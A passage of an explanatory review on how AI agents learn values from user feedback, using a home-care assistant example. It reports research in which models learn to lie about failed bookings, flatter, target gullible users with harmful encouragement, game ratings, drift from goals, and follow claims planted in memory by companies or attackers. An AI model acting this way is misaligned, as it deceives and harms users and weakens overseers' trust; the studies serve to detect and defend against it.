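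Planning only one step ahead doesn't remove the incentive either. Clickbait gets a good rating at once but loses the user's trust later. A short-sighted system therefore keeps choosing it, while one that plans further ahead would avoid it.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives and find a fault in each:

| Whose judgement counts | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| The person's at each moment | The system gains by making the person easier to please |
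| The person's at the end | Earlier objections count for nothing |
| The person's at the start | Old views persist, and the system may still change the person, as with Derek |
| The person's as it would have developed without the system | The system can't help anyone improve on that, and some harmful influence remains |
| The person's at each moment, provided the system leaves their development unchanged | Often only doing nothing qualifies |
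| The person's about the next step only | Clickbait |
| One version of the person that designers consider correct | Someone has to pick that version, and the system may still push the person away from it |
| Every version, none of which may fare worse than without the system | Often only doing nothing qualifies |

The last objective allows influence that every version of the person would welcome, such as teaching the father to use a pill box. It would rule out wearing down his sense of privacy, because the father as he was in the first week objects to that. But it would also rule out sending a message he now wants sent if any possible version of him rejects it.

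Carroll and colleagues assume that the system knows what every version of a person prefers and how those preferences change, which no real assistant does. Their examples are tiny and invented, but one counterexample is enough to show that an objective can fail. They don't show how often it would fail in a real household. They remain cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help friends whose preferences change without any theory of whose judgement counts.

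### Language models trained on users' reactions

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) reports the first detailed experiments on this problem with language models. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training. In each round, the model talked with simulated users, and the researchers trained it on the conversations that received a thumbs up or thumbs down.

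The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. When a booking tool failed, the model learned to tell users that the booking had gone through. When users in a therapy-like chat wanted to go back to drugs or violence, it learned to encourage them. Larger Gemma-2 models, with up to 27 billion parameters, developed similar behaviour.

The researchers then made only some of the therapy users "gameable", meaning that they rewarded harmful encouragement. These users were described in ways that implied they were gullible or relied too much on the chatbot. Even when only 2 per cent of users were gameable, the model learned to recognise them and give them harmful encouragement, while giving everyone else sound advice. This happened even when the descriptions didn't mark the gameable users as gullible. Such a pattern would hardly show in an average over all users, and the model scored no worse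 on standard tests for flattery and toxicity than it had before training.

Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. Adding safety examples, until they made up as much as three-quarters of the training data, did little to reduce the harm in therapy chats but improved the test scores, so the model looked safer than it was. Having GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped. In the booking task, though, the model stopped lying about failed bookings and began talking users out of the trip, for example by raising doubts about the weather. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that most training against manipulative outputs has had mixed success, and warns that rewarding true outputs can favour deception that is harder to detect.

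The researchers designed the simulated users to reward harmful replies, so the experiment shows that training can find such users if they exist, but not how many exist. Real ratings give some reason for concern. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) found that real conversations that could leave a person less able to judge or act independently received a larger share of thumbs up than conversations in general. That study didn't train a model on the ratings.

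Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, did train on real reactions. Users of the Meta AI chatbot can put a heart on a reply, and they do so for about one message in a thousand. The researchers trained one model to predict hearts, and then trained versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model partly to earn them. They compared these versions in live use, with at least a million prompts each:

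| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts | Replies containing "bye" | Change in helpfulness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.72% | – |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 2.0% | −4% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 2.8% | −16% |

People often put a heart on a friendly goodbye, so the chatbot learned to say goodbye more often, sometimes in the middle of a conversation. Han and colleagues found no targeting like that in the simulated experiment, but the gains were largest in role-play, relationship support and companionship. Their remedy was to put less weight on hearts. They also tried filtering out training examples that penalised proper refusals, but this made little difference.

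Both versions trained on hearts also ended about half as many replies with a question. Most of these questions were probably polite offers such as "How can I help you further?", so the finding is weak evidence about clarifying questions. But it suggests that if people react more warmly to a cheerful goodbye than to a question about privacy, training on their reactions will teach an assistant to stop asking questions it needs to ask.

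Zhu, Cahn and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation*, studied Ash, a mental-health chatbot from the company Slingshot AI. They trained a model to predict how users would behave after each reply, such as whether they would agree, show insight or come back another day. A separate language model drafted four replies at each turn, and the system sent the one with the best predicted effect. In 1,500 simulated conversations, the outcome depended on which effect the system favoured. The figures are changes from picking a draft at random, in percentage points except for the words:

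| What the system favoured | Users agree | Users show distress | Words per user message | Predicted return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement alone | +8.59 | −2.91 | −2.40 | +1.47 |
| Longer user messages | −4.60 | +2.40 | +3.21 | −1.08 |
| 26 signals combined | +1.25 | −0.08 | −0.31 | +1.54 |

Zhu and colleagues conclude that favouring agreement led users to disclose less, not to feel better. Users seemed less distressed, but they also wrote less. Favouring long messages led users to dwell on their troubles. Similarly, an assistant that always chose the wording most likely to get the father's agreement might report that he was content when he had simply stopped telling it things.

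Combining many signals avoided the worst of these effects, and the researchers used simulation to discard bad combinations before real users encountered them. They then trained a chatbot on the combined score and compared it with the existing version for three weeks, with about 6,700 users in each group. The share of users who returned after a day rose by 2.15 percentage points, and after a week by 2.60. Users showed more insight and agreed more often. The test doesn't show whether they agreed more because the replies were better or because the replies were more flattering. The researchers also chose the 26 weights by hand, so their values still determined what counted as a good reaction.

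### Is it enough not to train on the answers?

Many agents never train on the answers they collect. A language model with fixed weights, for example, just reads the father's answer and acts on it. Since nothing has rewarded the model for getting a yes from him, it seems to have no incentive to seek one.

This reply correctly describes the process in the Llama and Meta experiments, where repeated training strengthened whatever earned approval. But an agent can also gain from an answer without such training. In the four-draft experiment with Ash, choosing among a model's drafts was enough to produce flattery, even though the model itself never changed. The child in the career example doesn't need training on its parents' answers either. It only has to know that an answer will determine its score and plan accordingly.

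An assistant that calculates the value of information is in the same position whenever it asks the father for permission, because a yes lets it send a message worth 4 and a no leaves it with 0. A provider could also keep the weights fixed during use and then train the next version on users' conversations, but the incentive would then return one release later.

A model can also tell people what they want to hear without gaining anything from it. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) cites a study of 11 models. In 48 per cent of cases, the models affirmed whichever side of a moral conflict the user took. The human preference datasets that developers use for training rewarded this kind of flattery. So a model might tell the father that his tablets are his own business and then tell his daughter that she has a right to know.

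Outright manipulation seems less common in models that haven't been trained on the answers they receive. *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (2026) reports that rates of manipulation varied widely with the prompt and the scenario, and that the most extreme rates required instructions that explicitly permitted it, which deployed systems don't usually have. A model that manipulated more than others in one task didn't necessarily do so in another, so a good result in a sales test would be weak evidence of how a model would behave in a case about a father's home.

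Among deployed designs, Ash and the Meta AI versions trained on hearts fail the condition, because users' reactions shaped them. The rule-based robot tested in a rehabilitation centre comes closest. Experts decided in advance what each patient answer would lead to, so the robot gains nothing from getting one answer rather than another, as long as the rest of its software doesn't learn from patients. An assistant or coding agent that runs on a fixed language model meets the condition only if nothing selects its questions for the answers they are likely to get and its provider keeps those answers out of later training. A household can rarely check either of these requirements.

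The definition of riggable learning suggests a test that outsiders could run. A nurse could ask the plain question to a random sample of the fathers whom assistants have already asked. If 70 per cent of them said yes to the assistants and 50 per cent say yes to her, the assistants' way of asking has probably shifted the answers. Equal percentages wouldn't rule out a shift, because individual answers can flip while the average stays the same, as in the chess example. She would also have to compare each father's two answers, and allow for fathers who repeat their first answer to be consistent.

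## Can users or outsiders teach an agent the wrong values?

An agent with nothing to gain from a particular answer can still learn something false, because the people and documents it learns from may mislead it. Bad lessons can come from at least three sources. A user may teach the agent something that benefits them at another person's expense, as when the daughter tells the home-care assistant that her father doesn't mind her reading his messages. A group may give skewed feedback, as when the care home's night staff praise the assistant every time it ignores a resident's call bell. An outsider who never speaks to the agent may write something that ends up in its memory, such as a line in a leaflet that the assistant reads aloud to the father.

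No single defence covers all three. Checking where a claim came from may stop the leaflet, but it doesn't help with the daughter, who is a member of the household saying what she really wants.

### Users who teach for their own benefit

People seem more willing to get a machine to act dishonestly if they don't have to say so outright. In *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (2025), Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues had people instruct machine agents in tasks that offered an incentive to cheat. Requests for cheating increased when people could use training examples or a broad goal instead of telling the machine exactly what to do.

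Users can take either of these routes with an agent that learns during use. The daughter might never tell the assistant to spy on her father, but still thank it warmly whenever it mentions who visited him. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development, which led the research, reports that machines were often more willing than people to carry out fully dishonest instructions. Köbis and colleagues found that task-specific prohibitions made the machines comply less often but usually didn't stop them completely. The researchers built the temptation into the tasks, so the results don't show how often people would use an agent dishonestly at home.

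### Four readings of one sentence

Suppose the father has told the assistant not to tell his daughter about his health. Six weeks later, the assistant comes across the words "Tell my daughter everything". He may have changed his mind, he may mean only tonight's hospital appointment, or he may be sarcastic because she has just rung for the third time. Or the words may come from somebody else's letter, which he asked the assistant to summarise.

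Hossain, Shayoni and Morol (2026) point out in *CAPTURE* that all four cases can look the same when the agent has to decide what to remember. They built a system, also called CAPTURE, to tell the cases apart.

Companies already try to plant claims in AI assistants' memories. Over 60 days, Microsoft (2026) found 50 attempts by 31 companies to make assistants remember a company as a trusted source or recommend it. These were ordinary businesses, including some that offer health or financial advice, and they hid the instruction behind a button that promised a summary. An assistant that stores the instruction will treat it as the user's own preference. Microsoft says that success varied between assistants and over time, but it counted only attempts, so we don't know how many memories changed. All of the attempts were promotional, but someone could plant an instruction about who may see the father's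 health data in the same way.

Memory makes a single sentence last. *MemoryDojo*, a benchmark for attacks on agents' memory, describes the process as

M(t) = U(M(t − 1), record of session t)

where M(t) is the memory after session t and U is whatever procedure updates it. In *MemoryDojo* (2026), the attacker's text appears in one session only. If U stores it, the agent can retrieve it in later sessions, and its effects can build up.

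### What recency and source can't settle

An agent has two cheap clues about a new claim: how long ago something last confirmed the belief it contradicts, and whether the claim came from the user, a document or a tool. Hossain and colleagues prove that no rule using only these clues can avoid both kinds of error. For any given attacker,

(rate of accepting planted claims) + (rate of rejecting genuine ones) ≥ 1 − D

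D is the total variation distance between the distributions of clues for genuine and planted claims. It equals the largest difference in probability that any set of clues has between the two cases. D is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they never overlap.

For example, ignoring recency, suppose that 80 per cent of the father's genuine changes of mind reach the assistant in his own voice and the rest through documents. He also reads aloud 30 per cent of the claims an outsider plants, and the rest arrive in documents. D is then 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5. An assistant that believes only his voice accepts 30 per cent of the planted claims and rejects 20 per cent of the genuine ones, which adds up to 50 per cent, the lowest total possible. If the outsider gets the father to read 80 per cent of the planted claims aloud, D falls to 0, and no rule based on the source does better than tossing a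 coin.

Hossain and colleagues estimated D at about 0.34 in 480 matched pairs of genuine and planted claims, so the two error rates of any such rule would total at least 66 per cent. A filter that accepted only claims from the user was close to that minimum, accepting 21 per cent of planted claims and rejecting 46 per cent of genuine ones.

An agent can do better if it also considers the rest of the history, such as whether the father has gone back and forth on this before. A separate program that read whole histories classified 83.5 per cent of held-out cases correctly, so its two error rates total 33 per cent. However, the proof that history helps applies only to a fixed attacker, and an attacker who can see the conversation may imitate its patterns too.

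### When a question pays

The bound applies to an agent that must decide from the clues it has. Asking the father escapes it, because his answer is new information. Let e be the agent's chance of error if it decides unaided, κ the cost of asking, and ε the chance that the answer is wrong. If the agent then simply follows the answer, asking pays when

κ + ε < e

In the invented histories that Hossain and colleagues used, κ was about 0.09 and ε was 0.08, for a total of 0.17. If genuine and planted claims are equally common, the best rule based on recency and source has an error rate of about 0.33, so asking looks worthwhile. They present this comparison only as an illustration, because they measured the burden of asking on a different scale from the errors.

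In a real home, planted claims are probably rare. If one claim in 100 is planted, an assistant can believe every claim and be wrong only 1 per cent of the time, so by this condition it should never ask. But believing the one planted claim might expose the father's whole medical history. The value of information is therefore a better guide, because it takes the stakes into account.

The condition also assumes that answers are equally reliable for genuine and planted claims, and that the outsider can't influence them. The first assumption fails if the father habitually says yes, because he will then confirm both kinds of claim. The argument is also partly circular, as Hossain and colleagues acknowledge, because they use the user's confirmation as part of the test for whether a change is genuine. The theorem shows that a question can help, but provides little information about how accurate people's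 answers are.

The assistant can make a careless yes less likely by saying where a suggestion came from. The father has more reason to stop and think if it asks, "A letter you received says I should tell your daughter everything. Do you want that?" than if it asks, "Shall I keep your daughter informed?"

### Six responses and three timescales

CAPTURE estimates which of six responses fits a new claim. In the father's home they might look like this:

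| Response | When it would fit "Tell my daughter everything" |
|---|---|
| Keep the old belief | He was joking |
| Add a new belief | The assistant had no earlier record of what she may know |
| Narrow the old belief | He means hospital appointments, and the rest stays private |
| Revise the old belief | He has changed his mind |
| Quarantine the claim | The words came from a letter, so the assistant stores them without using them |
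| Ask | The assistant can't tell which of these applies |

The system asks when its probabilities are spread widely enough over the six responses. Hossain and colleagues set the threshold so that the system would ask at most once in 12 interactions. Because the threshold is fixed, it does not change with the stakes.

Many systems cannot narrow a belief to the settings where it holds. When simulated users wanted different things in different settings, CAPTURE narrowed the old belief in 71 per cent of cases, while a system that replaces old claims with new ones did so in 4 per cent.

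CAPTURE keeps stable values, preferences tied to a context, and passing goals in separate layers of memory. Its confidence in a belief fades in proportion to exp(−γt), where t is the number of days since something last confirmed the belief:

| Layer | γ per day | Confidence halves after | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | 0.01 | 69 days | "I keep my health to myself" |
| Contextual | 0.1 | 7 days | "My daughter can know about the hospital" |
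| Passing | 0.5 | 1.4 days | "I'm too tired to talk to her tonight" |

The halving times don't include a further adjustment that the system learns. The system replaces a stable belief only after the user makes two confident statements in separate sessions, or three in one session, so one remark can't redefine the father. A quarantined claim expires after 14 days unless something confirms it, and 58 per cent of the attacks that CAPTURE blocked ended this way.

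These settings would work badly for permissions. If the father withdraws his permission, the assistant should stop at once, without waiting for him to repeat himself in another session. His refusal also shouldn't lose half its force because he hasn't mentioned it for ten weeks. Designers could instead require more confirmation for claims that would do more harm if they were false. A refusal would then usually take effect immediately, but a planted "Never call the nurse" would still need checking.

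A separate safety check limits CAPTURE's responses, and nothing in CAPTURE's memory can loosen that check. When the researchers removed the check, attempts to get harmful responses succeeded 23 per cent of the time, up from 8 per cent.

### How well CAPTURE resists planted claims

The main test used 480 invented histories of 96 simulated users, whom the researchers had kept out of training. They compared CAPTURE with a source filter, a memory that favours recent claims, and a standard neural network trained on the same labelled examples:

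| | CAPTURE | Same training, simpler memory | Source filter | Recent claims win |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted claims followed | 11.5% | 15.9% | 20.0% | 51.6% |
| The same, when the attacker adapts | 24.7% | 27.9% | 22.1% | not tested |
| The same, with attacks by outsiders | 18.3% | 22.5% | 26.3% | 50.4% |
| Genuine changes followed | 83.5% | 82.1% | 74.1% | 85.7% |
| Jokes, slips and weak hints wrongly stored | 8.9% | 12.4% | 19.6% | 41.2% |

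CAPTURE beat the source filter on every measure here when the set of attacks was fixed. The standard network was close behind, so most of CAPTURE's lead over simpler methods came from the labelled examples. When an attacker knew how the system worked internally and reworded claims to exploit that, CAPTURE followed those claims more than twice as often. The source filter then did slightly better than CAPTURE, though the gap is small enough to be chance. The attacks by outsiders came from 12 people who had not seen the researchers' own attacks.

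How much these differences matter depends on how common planted claims are. If the rates in the table held in a real home and 10 of every 1,000 claims were planted, the source filter would follow two planted claims and miss 256 of the 990 genuine changes. CAPTURE would follow about one and miss 163. Even against the adaptive attacker, each would follow only two or three planted claims, so the larger difference is in how many genuine changes they miss. A designer might still prefer the filter if a single planted claim could do grave harm.

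Each method also did better against a different source of planted claims. With the filter, the agent followed 4.8 per cent of those in documents it had retrieved, compared with 7.0 per cent with CAPTURE. But when the user had pasted the claims into the conversation, the agent followed 43.6 per cent with the filter, compared with 17.5 per cent with CAPTURE. Pasted text accounted for about half of CAPTURE's failures. Another 21 per cent came from attackers who repeated a small shift over many turns, which looks much like a person gradually changing their mind.

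A system trained and tested on data from the same generator may have learned patterns specific to that generator. The researchers therefore tried CAPTURE on an independent benchmark, *HorizonBench* (2026), which has 4,245 questions about 360 simulated users over six months. Its users mention an event in their lives, and the model has to infer the new preference. How often such events change preferences is based on ratings that 160 real people gave over 13 weeks. CAPTURE scored 0.78 for revising beliefs and 0.72 for resolving contradictions, compared with 0.79 and 0.58 for the memory that favours recent claims. HorizonBench contains no planted claims and doesn't let a system ask questions, so it tests only part of the problem.

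In a third test, 40 people used a neutral assistant for two to three weeks and labelled the preferences a program had extracted from their conversations. The researchers then replayed the conversations to each system, with six planted claims added per person. CAPTURE followed 12 per cent of the planted claims and the source filter 15 per cent, with heavily overlapping margins of error. When CAPTURE asked a question, it received a perfect answer drawn from the participant's stored labels, so the study doesn't show how people respond when an assistant asks them about a planted claim.

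Most of this evidence is synthetic, and the preferences it covers mostly concern style and content, such as short answers or a favourite programming language. Only the user can say whether he likes short answers, but ethical preferences often affect other people, so an agent can establish that the father means what he says and still be wrong to act on it.

### When many people teach one system

A care home may have one assistant for all its residents, and a company may train one model on millions of users' reactions. When people share a system like this, they can exaggerate their preferences to get their way.

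Suppose five residents say when the assistant should stop playing music in the lounge. Their honest answers are eight, nine, nine, ten and ten in the evening, and the assistant uses the average, which is 9:12. The resident who wants eight can bring the average down to exactly eight by saying two in the afternoon. If the assistant uses the median, the middle answer, the result is nine either way, and she gains nothing by exaggerating.

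A method is strategyproof if nobody can gain by misreporting their preferences. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) shows that existing ways of training models on several people's preferences lack this property. In the worst case, one strategic person can make the result almost arbitrarily bad for the group by overstating a preference about something nobody cares about.

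But preventing this can lead to a worse policy. They prove that with k people, any strategyproof method can do k times worse than the best possible policy, even with unlimited feedback. With five residents, the group might get a fifth of the benefit that an honest, well-informed assistant could have given it. The proof uses a classic voting theorem, under which a strategyproof rule must either follow one fixed person or choose between two fixed options.

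This is again a worst case. Kleine Buening and colleagues propose a median-based method that gives people little reason to misreport, and even less as each person gives more feedback. Its result approaches the best policy as both the number of people and the feedback from each person grow. The method assumes that the system can adjust each feature of its behaviour independently. In the care home, that assumption would fail if later music in the lounge always meant more noise in the bedrooms.

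Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, prove that two simple rules are strategyproof in their model, meaning that no one can gain by misreporting their preferences. Under the first, people vote on each case separately, and the system counts only the direction of each preference, not its strength. If three residents slightly prefer to leave the corridor light on and it keeps two others awake all night, the light stays on. Under the second, the system picks a person at random and follows that person's preferences.

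Wojtowicz and colleagues also describe methods that maximise total welfare while capping the harm to any individual or group. A cap could protect the two residents who can't sleep, but the assistant would have to know how badly each resident is affected, and that may give residents a reason to exaggerate again.

*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) notes that people who supply feedback become strategic once they understand how a system combines it. Keeping the rule for combining feedback secret would make it harder to exploit, but residents need to know how the assistant reaches its decisions to be able to challenge them. A strategyproof rule can be made public because no one gains by giving false feedback.

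Feedback can also be skewed when nobody lies. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that the people giving it may be inattentive, ideologically motivated, or selected by how the platform recruits them. A strategyproof vote among the night staff would accurately record that they all prefer residents not to ring. The remedy is to ask the residents, or to make answering the bell a fixed rule that no vote can change.

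If what the father teaches stays in his home's memory, he can mislead only his own assistant. The harm spreads further if a company trains everyone's assistant on users' reactions. In experiments with small models, *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) found that one ordinary user's prompts and ratings could change what a model tells everyone. *Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (2025) warns that feedback from ordinary users could also tilt a model towards particular demographic groups or political interests.

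### Who may teach what

Letting each person teach the agent only about matters that are theirs to decide would also help against the self-interested user, whose claims are genuine. Let δ(i, s, a, v) be the attribution function with person i added as an input. Under this restriction, a statement by person j can change person i's mark only if j is i, or if i has authorised j to speak for them.

Suppose the father enjoys hearing who visits his neighbour, and praises the assistant whenever it tells him. Under this restriction, the assistant learns that he enjoys the news, but it can't learn from any amount of praise whether telling him invades the neighbour's privacy.

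People can still supply evidence about matters they have no right to decide:

| Lesson | Who may teach it | What others can contribute |
|---|---|---|
| The father doesn't mind his daughter knowing about missed tablets | The father | His daughter can report what he told her |
| The neighbour doesn't mind the assistant mentioning her visitors | The neighbour | The father can report that she agreed, and the assistant can check |
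| A missed dose of this drug is dangerous | The nurse | The father can describe his symptoms |
| Music in the lounge stops at nine | The residents together | Staff can explain what the noise does to their work |
| The assistant may ignore the legal limits on sharing health data | Nobody, while the system is in use | Anyone can ask the designers to review how they applied the law |

Household technology often gives authority to whoever controls the device. In *These cameras are just like the Eye of Sauron* (2026), a study of domestic workers in the UK, one participant's father had bought the household's device, and he alone could manage, delete or share its recordings. Another participant considered the neighbours' privacy when setting up devices, but nothing in the account suggests that the neighbours had a say. If the daughter buys the assistant, she may need access to its settings, but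 buying it doesn't entitle her to decide what her father counts as private.

*Families' Vision of Generative AI Agents for Household Safety* (2025) proposes separate privacy boundaries for a household's different agents. For example, what a child tells an AI therapist would reach the other agents only with explicit consent. The same boundaries could keep the father's conversations with the assistant out of an account his daughter manages.

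The restriction works only if the assistant knows who is speaking. If the daughter types on her father's tablet, the assistant may record her words as his. It could ask him to confirm any new permission in person before acting on it, though that adds another question and doesn't help if she is standing next to him.

It also leaves conflicts between people unresolved. If the father says that keeping quiet about a missed tablet protects his privacy and his daughter says that it harms her, both marks remain. The assistant still needs a value ordering to choose between them, and the designers have to decide who sets it.

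The assistant also can't always reach the person whose mark is in question. The neighbour, for example, may never speak to it. Until she does, it should rely on a cautious default from its designers, such as not reporting on people outside the household. An exception for emergencies would let it call for help if the father smells gas from her flat, without concluding that she doesn't mind being watched.

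## How far can learned values drift from what designers intended?

A rule that people may teach the assistant only about their own affairs limits who can change a mark, but not how far the changes can go. Even if the father gives only honest feedback about his own life, after a year the assistant might treat his privacy in a way that neither he nor its designers would have accepted at the start.

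### Telling drift from adaptation

Drift from designers' intent is the gradual movement of an agent's learned values or norms away from what its designers meant to allow. Even a large change is not drift if the designers meant to allow it. For example, if the father changes his mind in March and decides that his daughter may hear about missed tablets, the assistant starts telling her, as its designers intended.

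Tzeng and Dignum argue that systems should adapt as people's values shift over the years. But they point out that people also make short-term compromises and then return to their values. In their example, an employee who values transparency keeps something from a client during negotiations. An agent can therefore drift by treating an exception as a rule. The father might let his daughter see all his medical letters while she stays with him after his operation. If the assistant still forwards them to her a month after she has gone home, it has drifted, even though he once approved this.

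Whether a change counts as drift also depends on what one compares it with. Suppose the designers wrote that the assistant needs written consent before it shares health news with family. The father has told it on three separate evenings that his daughter may know everything, so it now tells her:

| Compared with | Has the assistant drifted? |
|---|---|
| The designers' text | Yes, because he put nothing in writing |
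| The designers' likely verdict | Probably not, if they asked for writing only to make sure he meant it |
| The interests of those affected | That depends on whether she uses the news to help him or to have him declared unfit to live alone |

Drift is easiest to check against the text, which is why most experiments use something like it, but this method counts sensible exceptions as drift. The designers' likely verdict fits the definition best, but somebody has to guess it, and an agent that guesses for itself could justify almost anything. Considering people's interests shows whether a change is bad, but not whether it is drift. It seems reasonable to use the text to detect possible drift, ask the designers about those cases, and consider people's interests when deciding whether to revise the text.

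### How small steps add up

Suppose the assistant gives privacy a weight w and safety a weight of 1 − w. The privacy weight starts at 0.5. The father enjoys the fuss his daughter makes whenever she hears some news, and each round of his feedback moves the weight 5 per cent of the way towards 0.1. After t rounds,

w = 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.95^t

| Rounds | Weight on privacy | Size of the latest step | Total change |
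|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.48 | 0.020 | 0.02 |
| 5 | 0.41 | 0.016 | 0.09 |
| 10 | 0.34 | 0.013 | 0.16 |
| 20 | 0.24 | 0.008 | 0.26 |
| 50 | 0.13 | 0.002 | 0.37 |

No step exceeds 0.02, so a safeguard that blocks larger steps never intervenes. The steps also shrink, so someone who looks only at the latest step would think the assistant's values were stabilizing.

The assistant's behaviour changes suddenly. If a message would add 4 to safety and take 6 from privacy, the assistant sends it when 4 × (1 − w) exceeds 6 × w, that is, when w is below 0.4. It withholds the message after five rounds and sends it after six.

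A floor limits the total, but its level matters: the assistant never sends this message with a floor of 0.45 but still sends it with a floor of 0.35. Designers therefore have to work out which decisions a floor would allow before they set it.

Attribution can drift by analogy even when a weight has a floor. Say the father agreed that his daughter should hear about hospital visits. A doctor's visit at home is much like a hospital visit, a missed tablet is a little like a reason for the doctor to visit, and a skipped lunch is a little like a missed tablet. If the assistant compares each new case only with the last one it accepted, it may end up treating permission to report hospital visits as permission to report what he eats. Comparing every case with his original words would prevent this.

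Updates to a whole system can add up in the same way. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that if each generation of an agent complies 1 per cent less with safety rules than the one before, compliance falls by about 40 per cent over 50 generations. This figure is calculated, not measured, so it doesn't show that real agents decline at a steady rate.

### Drift during a long task

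An agent can drift within a single task even when its weights and stored memory stay the same. In that case, the drift comes from its context, which is the instructions, messages and record of earlier actions that the model reads before each step.

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, had four models manage investments in a simulation. In one version, the models' goal was to maximise profits, but they were under pressure from emails and news reports to cut emissions. All four drifted to some degree. Their drift scores, out of a maximum of 1, ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 when the instructions only stated the goal, and were much lower when the instructions stressed it.

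*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with newer models, which kept to the goal almost perfectly for 30 steps. Only the older GPT-4o-mini drifted. But when the newer models took over after GPT-4o-mini had drifted, Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash continued in the wrong direction. With extended reasoning, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually recognised the right goal but struggled to return to it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini recovered consistently.

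Upgrading the father's assistant may therefore not undo its drift. A new model that first reads six months of messages to his daughter may conclude that they show how things are done in his home.

The direction of drift can depend on what a model already values. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents 12 tasks in a row and an instruction that favoured one value over another. One instruction was to export user records without anonymising them, under an authorised agreement. GPT-5 mini obeyed until the researchers added code comments arguing for privacy, after which it disobeyed almost every time. When the instruction was to protect privacy and the comments argued against it, GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 hardly changed their behaviour, but Grok Code Fast 1 began to export records that identified people.

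GPT-5 mini drifted far from its instruction, though the people in the records might have welcomed that. But it acted on comments it had not verified, so anyone able to edit the code could have caused the same drift.

Drift can stop growing. *Drift No More?* (2025) compared models in long conversations with a reference that kept to the goal, and found that the gap between them levelled off and that reminders reduced it. Levelling off is reassuring only if it happens early enough. The privacy weight in the example also levels off, but at 0.1.

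A conversation can also go wrong when nobody is pressing for a different goal. *Alignment Drift in Long-Term Human-LLM Interaction* (2026) describes a user who keeps refusing to write a report while the model keeps suggesting easier ways to write it. Eventually the model treats the user's continued talking as a sign that they want to finish the report before resting. The scene is illustrative, not experimental, but the home-care assistant could make the same mistake if the father says no and then stays to chat.

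### Drift through memory and training

Stored memory lets drift outlast a task. The agent as a whole then learns, even if the language model inside it doesn't change.

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, gave seven models invented histories of which past actions had earned good ratings. In one case, reassurance had earned good ratings, and Gemini 2.5 Pro advised a user who had been shot to breathe deeply. Across 40 cases in sales, service, medicine and finance, the models acted against the interests of users or other stakeholders 71.8 per cent of the time on average, but never did so without the histories. The researchers wrote the histories by hand, so the result shows how susceptible the models are, but not how often such histories arise.

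In a separate test, a customer-service agent built up its own memory over 100 simulated conversations. It behaved well until some time after the fiftieth, when it granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. It concluded that refunds earn high ratings, and its behaviour deteriorated abruptly. A cap on the size of each change would be hard to apply here, because it is hard to predict how much one sentence in a memory will change the agent's behaviour.

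Even memories of harmless tasks can make an agent less safe. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, let agents store lessons from ordinary household tasks and then gave them harmful instructions. As a control, they replaced the stored lessons with extra instructions of the same length. These are the shares of harmful instructions that the agents carried out:

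| Model | No additions | Extra instructions | Stored lessons |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 21.2% | 23.4% | 27.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30.1% | 26.8% | 36.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.5% | 24.5% | 32.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 25.3% | 22.7% | 27.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 15.6% | 16.0% | 24.5% |

The control suggests that the content of the lessons, not the length of the text, caused the rise. The lessons described how to get things done but included little about when to refrain. Adding memories of refusals reduced the harm but also led agents to refuse harmless requests. The home-care assistant has the same imbalance if it stores every message it sent successfully but nothing about the evenings when it was right not to send one.

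Memory can also carry a preference into situations where it doesn't belong. In *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026) gave eight models memories of a user's private habits and then a professional task. In one example, the user skims novels, and the agent must choose how thoroughly to check a large product catalogue before merging it. With memories of traits such as impatience or thrift, the models changed 38 to 83 per cent of the critical settings for the worse, compared with 5 to 12 per cent with neutral memories. When free to reply in conversation, the models rarely asked a question before acting.

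Dabas and colleagues refined their scenarios to provoke as much of this as possible, so these are worst-case figures. They also found that memory software often stores a preference without the setting in which the user expressed it, which makes it easy for an agent to apply the preference in the wrong setting. For example, it might shorten the nurse's report on the father's blood pressure because he likes short crossword clues.

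When training changes the model itself, the decline can be more gradual. Shao and colleagues found that the safety of two small models declined over 200 steps of training on coding tasks the models had generated themselves. Extra safety training afterwards raised one such model's share of safe responses from 59.5 to 62.75 per cent, which was still below its original level.

Stronger models have appeared since most of these experiments, and they may resist drift better. The improvement from GPT-4o-mini to the models Menon and colleagues tested gives some reason to expect this, at least for pressure within a task. There is less reason to expect it for memory, because Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 were among the models that misapplied private habits.

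### When the agent correctly learns a bad norm

An agent can drift far from its designers' intent by accurately learning the norms of the people around it. Suppose the care home's staff act on complaints from residents whose families visit and ignore complaints from residents who have nobody. They thank the assistant for passing on the first kind of complaint and sigh when it passes on the second. After a month, it predicts their reactions perfectly and stops passing on the second kind. An assistant that was better at learning norms would have stopped sooner.

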